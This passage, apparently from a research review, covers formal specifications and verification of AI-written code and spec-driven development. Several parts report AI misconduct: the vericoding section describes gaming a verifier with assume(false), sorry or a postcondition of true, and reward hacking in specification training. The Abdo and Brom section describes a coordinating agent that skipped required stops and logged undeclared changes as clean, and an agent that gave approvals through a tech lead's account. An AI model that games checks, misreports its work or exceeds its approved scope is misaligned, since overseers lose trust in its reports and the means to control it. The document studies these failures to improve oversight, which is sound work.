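Only 7 meets both new conditions. The second is easy to forget when someone takes "largest" to mean "nothing is larger", a description that also fits 100.

To prove a program with a loop correct, the verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. A normal version of `Largest` sets m to the first number, then compares m with each of the others in turn and keeps the larger as m. Its invariant is that m is the largest of the first i numbers. This is true at the start, when i is 1. If it is true for some i, it is still true after the next comparison, when i has grown by one. When the loop ends, i is the length of the list, so m is the largest number in it. The argument works for a list of any length, and the verifier never has to run the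 program.

Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the programmer or a model writes the proof, often with automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A check can fail because the program is wrong, because the solver couldn't reach an answer, or because the proof needs more detail.

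Weak specifications also make other parts of a program harder to verify. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called method's specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that returns the maximum of a list and a caller that needs this maximum to be an element of the list. If the specification requires only that nothing in the list is larger than the result, Dafny can't verify the caller, even though the called method is correct.

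### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", which generates code from a description in ordinary language. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Some came from earlier verification benchmarks. Language models produced others by translating programming exercises or the documentation of mathematical libraries into formal specifications, or by translating specifications between the three languages.

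In each task, the model received a specification and had to write both the program and its proof. On most tasks, it had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The researchers ran nine models on about 2,200 to 2,400 tasks in each language.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
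| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline figures are in the middle column, so someone using a single model would have done noticeably worse. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because it has to account for the limited size of numbers in real Rust programs. They attribute the low Lean score mainly to models having been trained on Lean for mathematics more than for code.

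A model can pass a verifier without proving its code correct if it is allowed to edit the wrong part of the file. For example, `assume(false)` in Dafny or Verus makes any later claim provable, because everything follows from a false assumption, and `sorry` in Lean marks a proof as missing but still lets the program compile. A model could also replace the postcondition with `true`. The benchmark's software rejected the first two tricks and prevented the third by locking the specifications.

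The researchers then read five random successes for each language and task source. They found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. About one in four of these successes therefore proved something other than what the task's source intended. When a specification was too weak, the model could satisfy it with a trivial program. The researchers count this as correct behaviour, which is reasonable in the sense that the model had only the specification to work from.

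In a separate test on about 157 tasks, the models also received the description in ordinary language. This didn't raise the share of tasks solved by at least one model, which went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. The test reverses the usual comparison by adding an instruction to a scaffold, in this case the specification. But the verifier checked programs only against the specification, so the score wouldn't have changed if a description had led a model to write the program the user wanted instead of a trivial one that the specification also allowed.

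### Success rates in late 2026

Proof rates have since risen a lot, although nobody appears to have rerun the whole benchmark. The nearest comparison is VERINA, which supplied 189 of the Lean tasks. In 2025 the best single model solved 15.3% of them, and all nine models together solved 25.4%. According to *Eureka* (2026), four agent systems that revise their work using Lean's feedback now prove at least 84.7% of VERINA. General-purpose models without such a system prove 10.6% to 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per problem. The conditions differ, and some systems receive a finished program and write only the proof. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the feedback loop matters more than the number of attempts.

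The strongest result is on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive programming problems in Rust. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. Much smaller models did nearly as well. Claude Haiku 5.5, at medium effort, proved all ten theorems in a sample for about $0.50 each.

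Earlier in 2026, the best model had proved 13.95% of the VeriContest problems. It had one attempt at each in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean with up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. Lean probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because when Serbanuta and colleagues tried Opus 5.5 with the benchmark's own Verus setup on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one.

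In these experiments, the model received both the program and the specification, so they did not test whether it could write a specification. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the description 92% of the time but a correct specification only 48% of the time. These figures are from May 2026, and newer models probably do better. Even so, proofs of short programs have become easy to produce, so the specification is now the part most likely to be wrong.

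Machine-checked proofs are beginning to cover larger programs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input". How useful this is to a user depends on what "correct" means in the theorem. An obvious requirement is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a library that copied every file unchanged would meet that requirement without making any file smaller.

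### Programs that verify with almost nothing to prove

Vempaty and colleagues show that a verification rate can mean little. They reproduced a published system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula that writes programs in Dafny, verifies them and converts them to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of Python exercises. They checked whether the verifier accepted each program, whether the accepted program had any postcondition, and whether at least one of its postconditions referred to a condition or function defined in a separate specification.

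| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted the program (share of all programs) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Any postcondition (share of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Postcondition tied to a separate specification (share of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked some useful properties, such as whether the program would finish, but it had no general definition of a correct answer to check the program against. The expected answers for particular inputs appeared only as `expect` statements, which are ordinary tests that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs.

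Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's standard tests and 1,270 passed a more thorough set. The verifier had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted programs failed the thorough tests.

Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the original system, whose example prompt contained no postcondition for the model to imitate. They also warn against reading too much into the 1.9%. A program that doubles a number might have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete and useful but fails the third level because it doesn't refer to a separate specification. A postcondition that does refer to one can still be worthless, since that specification could simply be `true`. The third level is a rule from the researchers' own system, VCG, and other people have no reason to follow it in their programs. The 94.7% is better evidence, because a program without a postcondition has no stated result to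 prove, whatever its conventions.

VCG enforces the rule, so every program it counts as verified reaches the third level. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the conversion to Rust, and errors in the tests.

Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which test the precondition and postcondition as well as the program. The rest probably failed because of their specifications, since the code and the proof had already passed. A model can evidently write a correct program and prove it against a specification that an incorrect program could also satisfy.

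### Gaps that experts leave

Models wrote the specifications in that study. People could write them instead, but that is slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs, more than four hours per program.

Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. IronFleet is a verified system, written in Dafny, that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. A computer that gets no reply resends its request, even though the first copy may have arrived. If the request is to transfer money, the system must recognise the duplicate and make the transfer exactly once. IronFleet's program removed duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Fonseca and colleagues disabled this removal with a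 small patch, and the faulty program still passed verification.

Nobody using the original program would have noticed the gap, because the code did more than its specification required. The gap matters when somebody changes the code. A coding agent told to simplify IronFleet could delete the same feature, see the proof succeed and correctly report that the system still met its specification.

Besides the IronFleet case, Silva and colleagues cite a later tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug would have let an incorrect program pass verification.

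### Certificates of weakness and strength

Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to replace opinions about specifications with evidence that Dafny can check. Their definition of strength depends on how many results a specification permits. For an input x, let

A(x) = all results y for which Post(x, y) is true.

A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. With the postcondition "at least 0", A([5, 3, 7]) contains every whole number from 0 up. With the two better postconditions, it contains only 7.

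To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the method twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification permits a single result.

If two calls each return the largest number in the same list, their results, m₁ and m₂, must be equal. Since m₂ is in the list and m₁ is at least as large as everything in the list, m₁ ≥ m₂. By the same argument, m₂ ≥ m₁, so they are equal. If the specification requires only a result of at least 0, the two calls could return 0 and 7, so their equality can't be proved.

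Dafny sometimes needs hints to prove a true statement, so a failed proof doesn't show that the specification is weak. DafnyCert therefore also looks for a counterexample. It makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and runs them alongside the original on up to 200 generated inputs. If an altered version gives a different result, the specification permits both results and is weak.

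One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the calculation with "return 0", and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0. Anyone can confirm this by running both programs, without trusting DafnyCert.

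DafnyCert settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically (91.3%), and the researchers completed the rest with extra work. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong. These counts don't show how often specifications are weak in general, because the methods came from benchmarks, and for the larger benchmark a model had been asked to write both weak and strong specifications.

The results also indicate how well people judge specifications. Human annotators had labelled each specification in Dafny-Synthesis, the smaller benchmark. The figures imply that they labelled 185 as strong, of which 19 (about 10%) were weak. Labels in the larger benchmark were based on how a model had produced each specification, and they were far less accurate. In single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak.

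A strong specification can still be wrong, like one in Dafny-Synthesis that permits only one result for each input, but not the result the task describes. DafnyCert can also classify a specification as weak when it is exactly what the user wanted. If a search for 4 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 may return either position, a good specification permits both, and DafnyCert would classify it as weak. The certificate identifies a specific question that only the user can answer, such as whether it matters which 4 the program finds.

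### Testing a specification with examples

Examples can also expose a faulty specification, and most people find them easier to write than a proof. In Dafny, verifying an ordinary test instead of running it checks the specification. Suppose a test calls `Largest` on [5, 3, 7] and asserts that the result is 7. If the program is correct but its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0, the test passes when run, but the verifier rejects it because the postcondition doesn't imply that the result is 7.

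In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 110 Dafny programs. They gave two models each program with a description and tests, and the models had to add the specification and whatever else the proof needed. The models succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight rounds of corrections. The researchers found that 96.4% of the specifications were logically equivalent to ones written by experts.

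The tests contributed to that result. In seven of the 165 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the program verified against its specification, but the postcondition was too weak to imply the expected answers. Without the tests, Dafny would have accepted all seven.

Tests of this kind can miss a specification that is too strict. One generated specification required a search to return the first position of a number, although the description allowed any position. Faria and colleagues caught this with assertions that should fail. For a list with the same number at both ends, the specification is too strict if the verifier can prove that the search returns the first position. Four of the 110 specifications differed from the experts' versions, either because they were too strict or because they lacked a precondition, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after such tests.

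Another approach is to give the specification wrong answers and count how many it rejects, much as Lahiri proposed for measuring completeness. Huang and colleagues run a program to get its real output, and a language model then suggests plausible wrong ones. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, they compare two specifications on four wrong answers:

| Input | Wrong answer | Nothing in the list is larger | Also requires the result to be in a non-empty list |
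|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The first specification scores 1 out of 4 and the second scores 3 out of 4. The second's one failure suggests that it lacks a rule for empty lists.

Huang and colleagues use these scores to train models to write specifications. Rewarding only acceptance by the verifier would again allow reward hacking, because the postcondition `true` would always earn full marks, while an informative postcondition that Dafny couldn't prove would earn less. Rewarding only the rejection of wrong answers would also fail, because an impossible postcondition rejects the right answer too. Without the reward for verification, one small model's specifications rejected more wrong answers (29.4% instead of 22.2%),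 but Dafny could prove fewer of them than before this training began.

This method gets its expected answers by running the existing program, so it treats a bug as correct behaviour. The same can happen when a model writes tests after reading faulty code. This is acceptable for documenting code that already works, but for new code the examples have to come from what the user wants.

Even with good examples, it can be hard to tell a bad specification from a failed proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct examples and couldn't prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing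 specifications for 28% of the problems.

The human specifications, which experts had written and reviewed for every problem, did little better. The same model could prove that they accepted all the correct examples in only 30% of cases. Most of the failures therefore probably came from invalid Rocq code and unfinished proofs. None of the models' specifications that accepted every correct example was then shown to accept a wrong example. The 28% measures how well late-2025 models handled Rocq and is only weak evidence that they misunderstood the problems.

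The results of Faria and colleagues (96%) and Yang and colleagues (28%) differ mainly because the tasks differed. Dafny proves many simple facts automatically, and the models in the first study could revise their specifications after seeing which tests failed. This suggests that someone who wants a model to write specifications could supply a few examples with known answers and have the verifier check them against the specification alone.

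### Theorems in Lean

AI-written mathematics has the same weak point. Lean's small kernel can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lecture 14*, so a reader needn't follow a long argument to know that it is valid. But the reader still has to confirm that the formal statement says what was meant. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, warns that a successful check "can still certify the wrong theorem" if somebody translated the statement badly. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may state something different. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. Definitions need the same care as the final statement, because a theorem that uses a wrong definition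 is about a different object. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), wrote that he had always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalise definitions. Checking a page of definitions is far less work than checking a proof of several hundred pages, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

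## Who writes the scaffold and who reads it

A coding agent can change thousands of lines of code in one session, more than most people will read. People could instead review something shorter, such as the specification the agent worked from. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) argues that specifications in ordinary language should replace code as the main thing people write and review. A drawn path saves similar effort with a robot, because a person can check a few points on a picture before the arm moves.

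### The oversight argument

The argument assumes that a reviewer actually reads the scaffold and understands it, that the scaffold covers what matters, and that the output follows it. A reviewer who approves a specification learns little about the program if they misread the specification, if it omits an important requirement or if the agent ignores it.

Formal specifications are hard to understand, even for experts. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. It points out that nothing protects users who misunderstand a property they have written, because the tool applies it as written. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that such specifications are not inherently readable, and that experts overestimate how readable they are. Ordinary language is easier to read but more ambiguous.

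AfterVibe provides some evidence on coverage. A language model reads a finished coding session, both the conversation and the code, and writes a specification. A second agent that has seen neither then rebuilds the change from the specification alone. The rebuilt code receives a score out of 6:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of required behaviours present + 1 if a judge model finds that it matches the original intent.

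Paltenghi and Chandra applied this to 72 real changes at a company and compared several kinds of specification.

| Specification given to the second agent | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own summary for reviewers | 2,129 | 4.23 |
| Recovered by the model, kept short | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Recovered by the model, standard | 6,960 | 5.06 |
| Recovered by the model, with code details | 11,836 | 5.55 |

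The original changes were five to six times as long as the standard specifications, so a reviewer would have much less to read. But only 54.4% of the changes rebuilt from those specifications passed all three checks. More detail raised the score, partly because the longest specifications copied names from the code, but also gave the reviewer more to read. In one example, the specification distinguished a failure to read a record from a failure to delete it. The developer's summary didn't, and the agent that worked from the summary treated the two failures as the same.

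This test measures whether an agent can build from a specification. A person reading the specification might still miss a mistake in it, and Paltenghi and Chandra leave human review to future work. The model also had the finished code in its input when it wrote the specification, so it may have described some bugs as intended behaviour.

### Specifications that agents write

In spec-driven development, developers and agents write a specification first, and the agent then writes the code from it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro guide them through a series of documents, typically a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. These are structured but written in ordinary language, so a verifier can't prove that a program meets them. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes three degrees of authority that a specification can have. A *spec-first*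 document guides the initial code and may then go out of date. Developers maintain a *spec-anchored* document alongside the code and use tests to keep the two aligned. In *spec-as-source* development, they edit only the specification, and the agent generates the code from it.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) examined how people use spec-driven development. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released a tool for it; the other 13 were users. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and studied 266 active repositories from SpecMine, their collection of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories.

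Agents drafted the specifications for nearly all of these people, who supplied the intent and reviewed the draft. People wrote specifications themselves mainly for the most uncertain work. The participants' codes in the paper's appendix show how they reviewed the drafts:

| Review of the specification | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Read it in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read part of it or skimmed it | 1 | 6 |
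| Left the review mainly to agents | 1 | 4 |
| Not recorded | 2 | 0 |

Only three of the 13 users read their specifications in full, and all three worked in organisations that had adopted spec-driven development as a formal process. Partial reading can be sensible, since one tool maker regarded the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria as the parts that state intent, and the rest as context for the agent. But a reader who skips the rest has to trust that it contains nothing important.

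Nearly all participants checked the code with tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding and still be consistent with one another. Some participants reduced this risk by setting the acceptance criteria or defining the tests themselves. Of the 11 who did something like this, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. That fits the idea that a little human effort is more useful on acceptance criteria than on reading code, but the participants' descriptions don't show that their programs had fewer bugs.

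Specifications can also grow too long to save much reading. Excluding OpenSpec's records of individual changes, the median repository had 19 specifications of 673 words each, or roughly 13,000 words. An estimated 77.6% of specifications included details of how to build the software, although users of the two most widely used tools are told to put such details elsewhere.

### What repositories can't show about reading

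The public records contain little evidence that anyone besides the author read the specifications. In the 266 repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 inline comments on specifications. Most of the human comments were replies, and people started only 112 threads, in 31 repositories. In 210 repositories, specifications had no inline comments.

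People may have read the files without being counted in these figures. A colleague might read a specification and have nothing to add, or discuss it in a meeting. Some projects save specifications directly to the repository, skipping the step where GitHub would record a review. The figures also can't confirm who wrote a file with a single recorded author, because a developer who saves an agent's draft may be listed as its author.

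A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person read the change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study of a financial technology startup where someone other than the author had to approve each change. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

### Whether the agent keeps to the document

Agents sometimes depart from a specification a person has approved. One interviewee told Agarwal and colleagues that the agent "just goes off the rails" and does things nobody asked for.

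Abdo and Brom looked for such departures in their own work with Claude Code. Their workflow requires the user to approve every stage, and an agent may change only the files listed for its task. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds an undeclared change, it is supposed to stop.

Across nine projects and parts of projects, the coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four. Many of these changes came from the computing environment or from requests the researchers had made partway through. The agents carrying out the tasks mostly kept to their files and left only one undeclared change in the project folder, which the check caught. The check was weak because the coordinating agent both ran it and decided what to do about the result. The agent also recorded some undeclared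 changes as clean. Because the check was only an instruction, the agent could ignore it, but a script could enforce it by blocking the next step.

Written limits can still have a large effect. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues, with 76 pairs of tasks, that tested ending the prompt with a short statement of what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. This is one of the few controlled results in favour of written structure.

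### Reading a description of the finished code

A description derived from the finished program avoids the problem of an agent departing from its plan. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach by adapting literate programming, an older idea in which programmers combine code with an explanation written for human readers. The model first writes Python code, and a program then translates it into structured English. Fixed rules produce most of the translation, while a language model writes short phrases for calls to software libraries, whose names often mean little to a layperson.

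Suppose a user asks for a program that combines two scores, A and B, without giving a formula. The description of the program might show that it calculates (A + B) / 2, so a user who wanted the sum can see the mistake without reading Python.

Users don't have to read the whole description. A language model links each requirement in the request to the matching lines and asks the user about possible mismatches. The user can accept a suggested correction, keep the line as it is or explain what they meant, and the system changes the code accordingly. The description starts as a report on the output and becomes a scaffold once the user corrects it. An automatic checker then runs a limited search for inputs that would break any stated properties.

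Yuan and colleagues first studied about 200 bugs from each of two models. Between 82% and 83% of the bugs were visible in the descriptions. Vague or incomplete requests had caused nearly half of these visible bugs, and most of the others involved technical details, such as which library function to call, that a layperson couldn't be expected to judge.

They then tested the system with a language model playing the user. Between 28.7% and 73.2% of the original programs passed all the tests, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 65.4% to 93.5% passed after review. However, the simulated user could see the correct program, while real users often have a less exact idea of what they want.

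The study with real users had only eight participants, half of them professional programmers. Each worked on eight tasks for which the first program had failed. They used four methods, including TiCoder, with only two people per method on each task. Participants rated the new system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it, and found it less laborious than TiCoder. Since every program started out faulty, the study can't show how often a review would lead someone to damage a correct one. It also had no group that simply read the code and asked for changes in their own words.

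The number of questions is a practical obstacle. With GPT-5.4, the system asked an average of about nine questions per task on general programming problems and 86 on a set of difficult finance problems. At half a minute each, 86 questions would take 43 minutes to answer. About half of the answers on the finance problems led to a change in the code, but few people would answer that many questions with equal care.

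### Comparisons with direct prompting

By the appendix's coding, 18 of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said specifications made their agents' work more reliable, though they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same period. A team that had compared spec-driven work with another approach wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long.

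The closest controlled evidence concerns *context files*, such as AGENTS.md, which usually tell an agent about a project's structure, tools and conventions rather than the task at hand. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. They compared the developers' files with model-written ones and with no file.

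Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the model-written ones lowered it by 2 points. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, but neither kind differed significantly from having no file. The developers' files raised costs by up to 19%, and the model-written ones raised them by an average of 23%.

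The agents did follow the files. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. As with the plans in Han and Zhang's small image generators, control over behaviour didn't bring better results. The tests may have missed some benefits, because they checked whether the code worked and not whether it followed the project's conventions. The researchers had also used a model to write detailed task descriptions, which left less for a context file to add.

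Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with newer models:

| Context available to the agent | Claude Code: runs that passed | Codex: runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Notes to look up when needed | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

With only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, the study would have missed even a 30-point improvement about four times in ten, so it is weak evidence that the files have no effect. Its explanation is plausible, though. Khatri examined runs that had nearly passed and found programming mistakes or poor design choices that the project's file wouldn't have prevented. In one case, the hidden tests required a program to renew its login before it expired, but the agent's version renewed it only after a failure. A specification for that task could have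 stated the requirement, so we can conclude little from the result about spec-driven development.

Context files may still save time. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because the analysis wasn't planned in advance. The analysis also covers only five tasks, too few to rule out chance.

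A direct comparison would give people the same tasks and the same amount of time, with or without a specification. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered study in which developers will refine a specification and its tests. All participants will use the same workflow, so the results won't show whether direct prompting would have worked as well.

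### Time, skill and upkeep

Spec-driven development moves much of the work from coding to planning. One person told Agarwal and colleagues that the plan used 80% of their tokens. Several users found long specifications tiring to read, while some tool makers said a concise one was easier to review than code. The person who writes a specification does the work, but whoever maintains the program later gets much of the benefit. This may help explain why individuals often liked the method while their teams resisted it.

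Writing a good specification also takes skill, because a person has to notice which requirements are missing. This is easy to get wrong, and even experts have labelled weak formal specifications as strong. A thorough specification may not be enough either, since SpecBench's agents had one and still built features that didn't work together.

Specifications need upkeep. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites work by Treude and Baltes that found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. An outdated file can do harm because agents tend to obey it. In an example from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a team had switched from `print` to a logging system but left the old rule to use `print` in its instruction file. Claude Code typically noticed the conflict and mentioned it in its final message, but still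 used `print`.

In tests of two agents across 40 projects, the agents followed an outdated documentation file in most cases, even though it conflicted with the existing code. When one added sentence told them to trust the code in such conflicts, they followed the code in nine out of ten cases.

A rule that the code always overrides the specification would be a mistake when the code is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes, while the code allows 60. The agent may have made an error, or the team may have later chosen 60 and forgotten to update the specification. In the first case, the rule would make the agent's error the new standard. An automatic comparison can find the conflict, but someone who knows what the team wants has to resolve it.

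### Drafting as a way to decide

Besides supporting oversight, drafting a specification can help people find out what they want, even when an agent writes it. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that the "act of authoring a specification clarifies the objective even to yourself." Another reads the agent's draft and asks, "is that what I want?" A wrong guess in the draft can alert people to a decision they hadn't realised they needed to make.

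Nine of the 21 participants reported a benefit of this kind. One of them thought direct prompting worked much better than detailed plans and didn't report that the agent's work became more reliable. The specification seems to have helped that person mainly as a way to think.

TiCoder's user study lends this some support, because people judged proposed answers more accurately than they supplied their own. But a fluent draft can make the agent's assumptions look like decisions the user has already made. The benefit also depends on the user reading the draft, and most of the interviewed users read drafts only in part or left the reading to agents. Questions from the agent may work better for them, because a question is harder to skim than a document.

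Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two benefits. One group would write a specification and give it to the agent, a second would write one but withhold it, and a third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, and better than the third, the benefit would come from thinking the task through. People could then throw the specification away once the code was finished, as three of the interviewees already do, instead of keeping it up to date.
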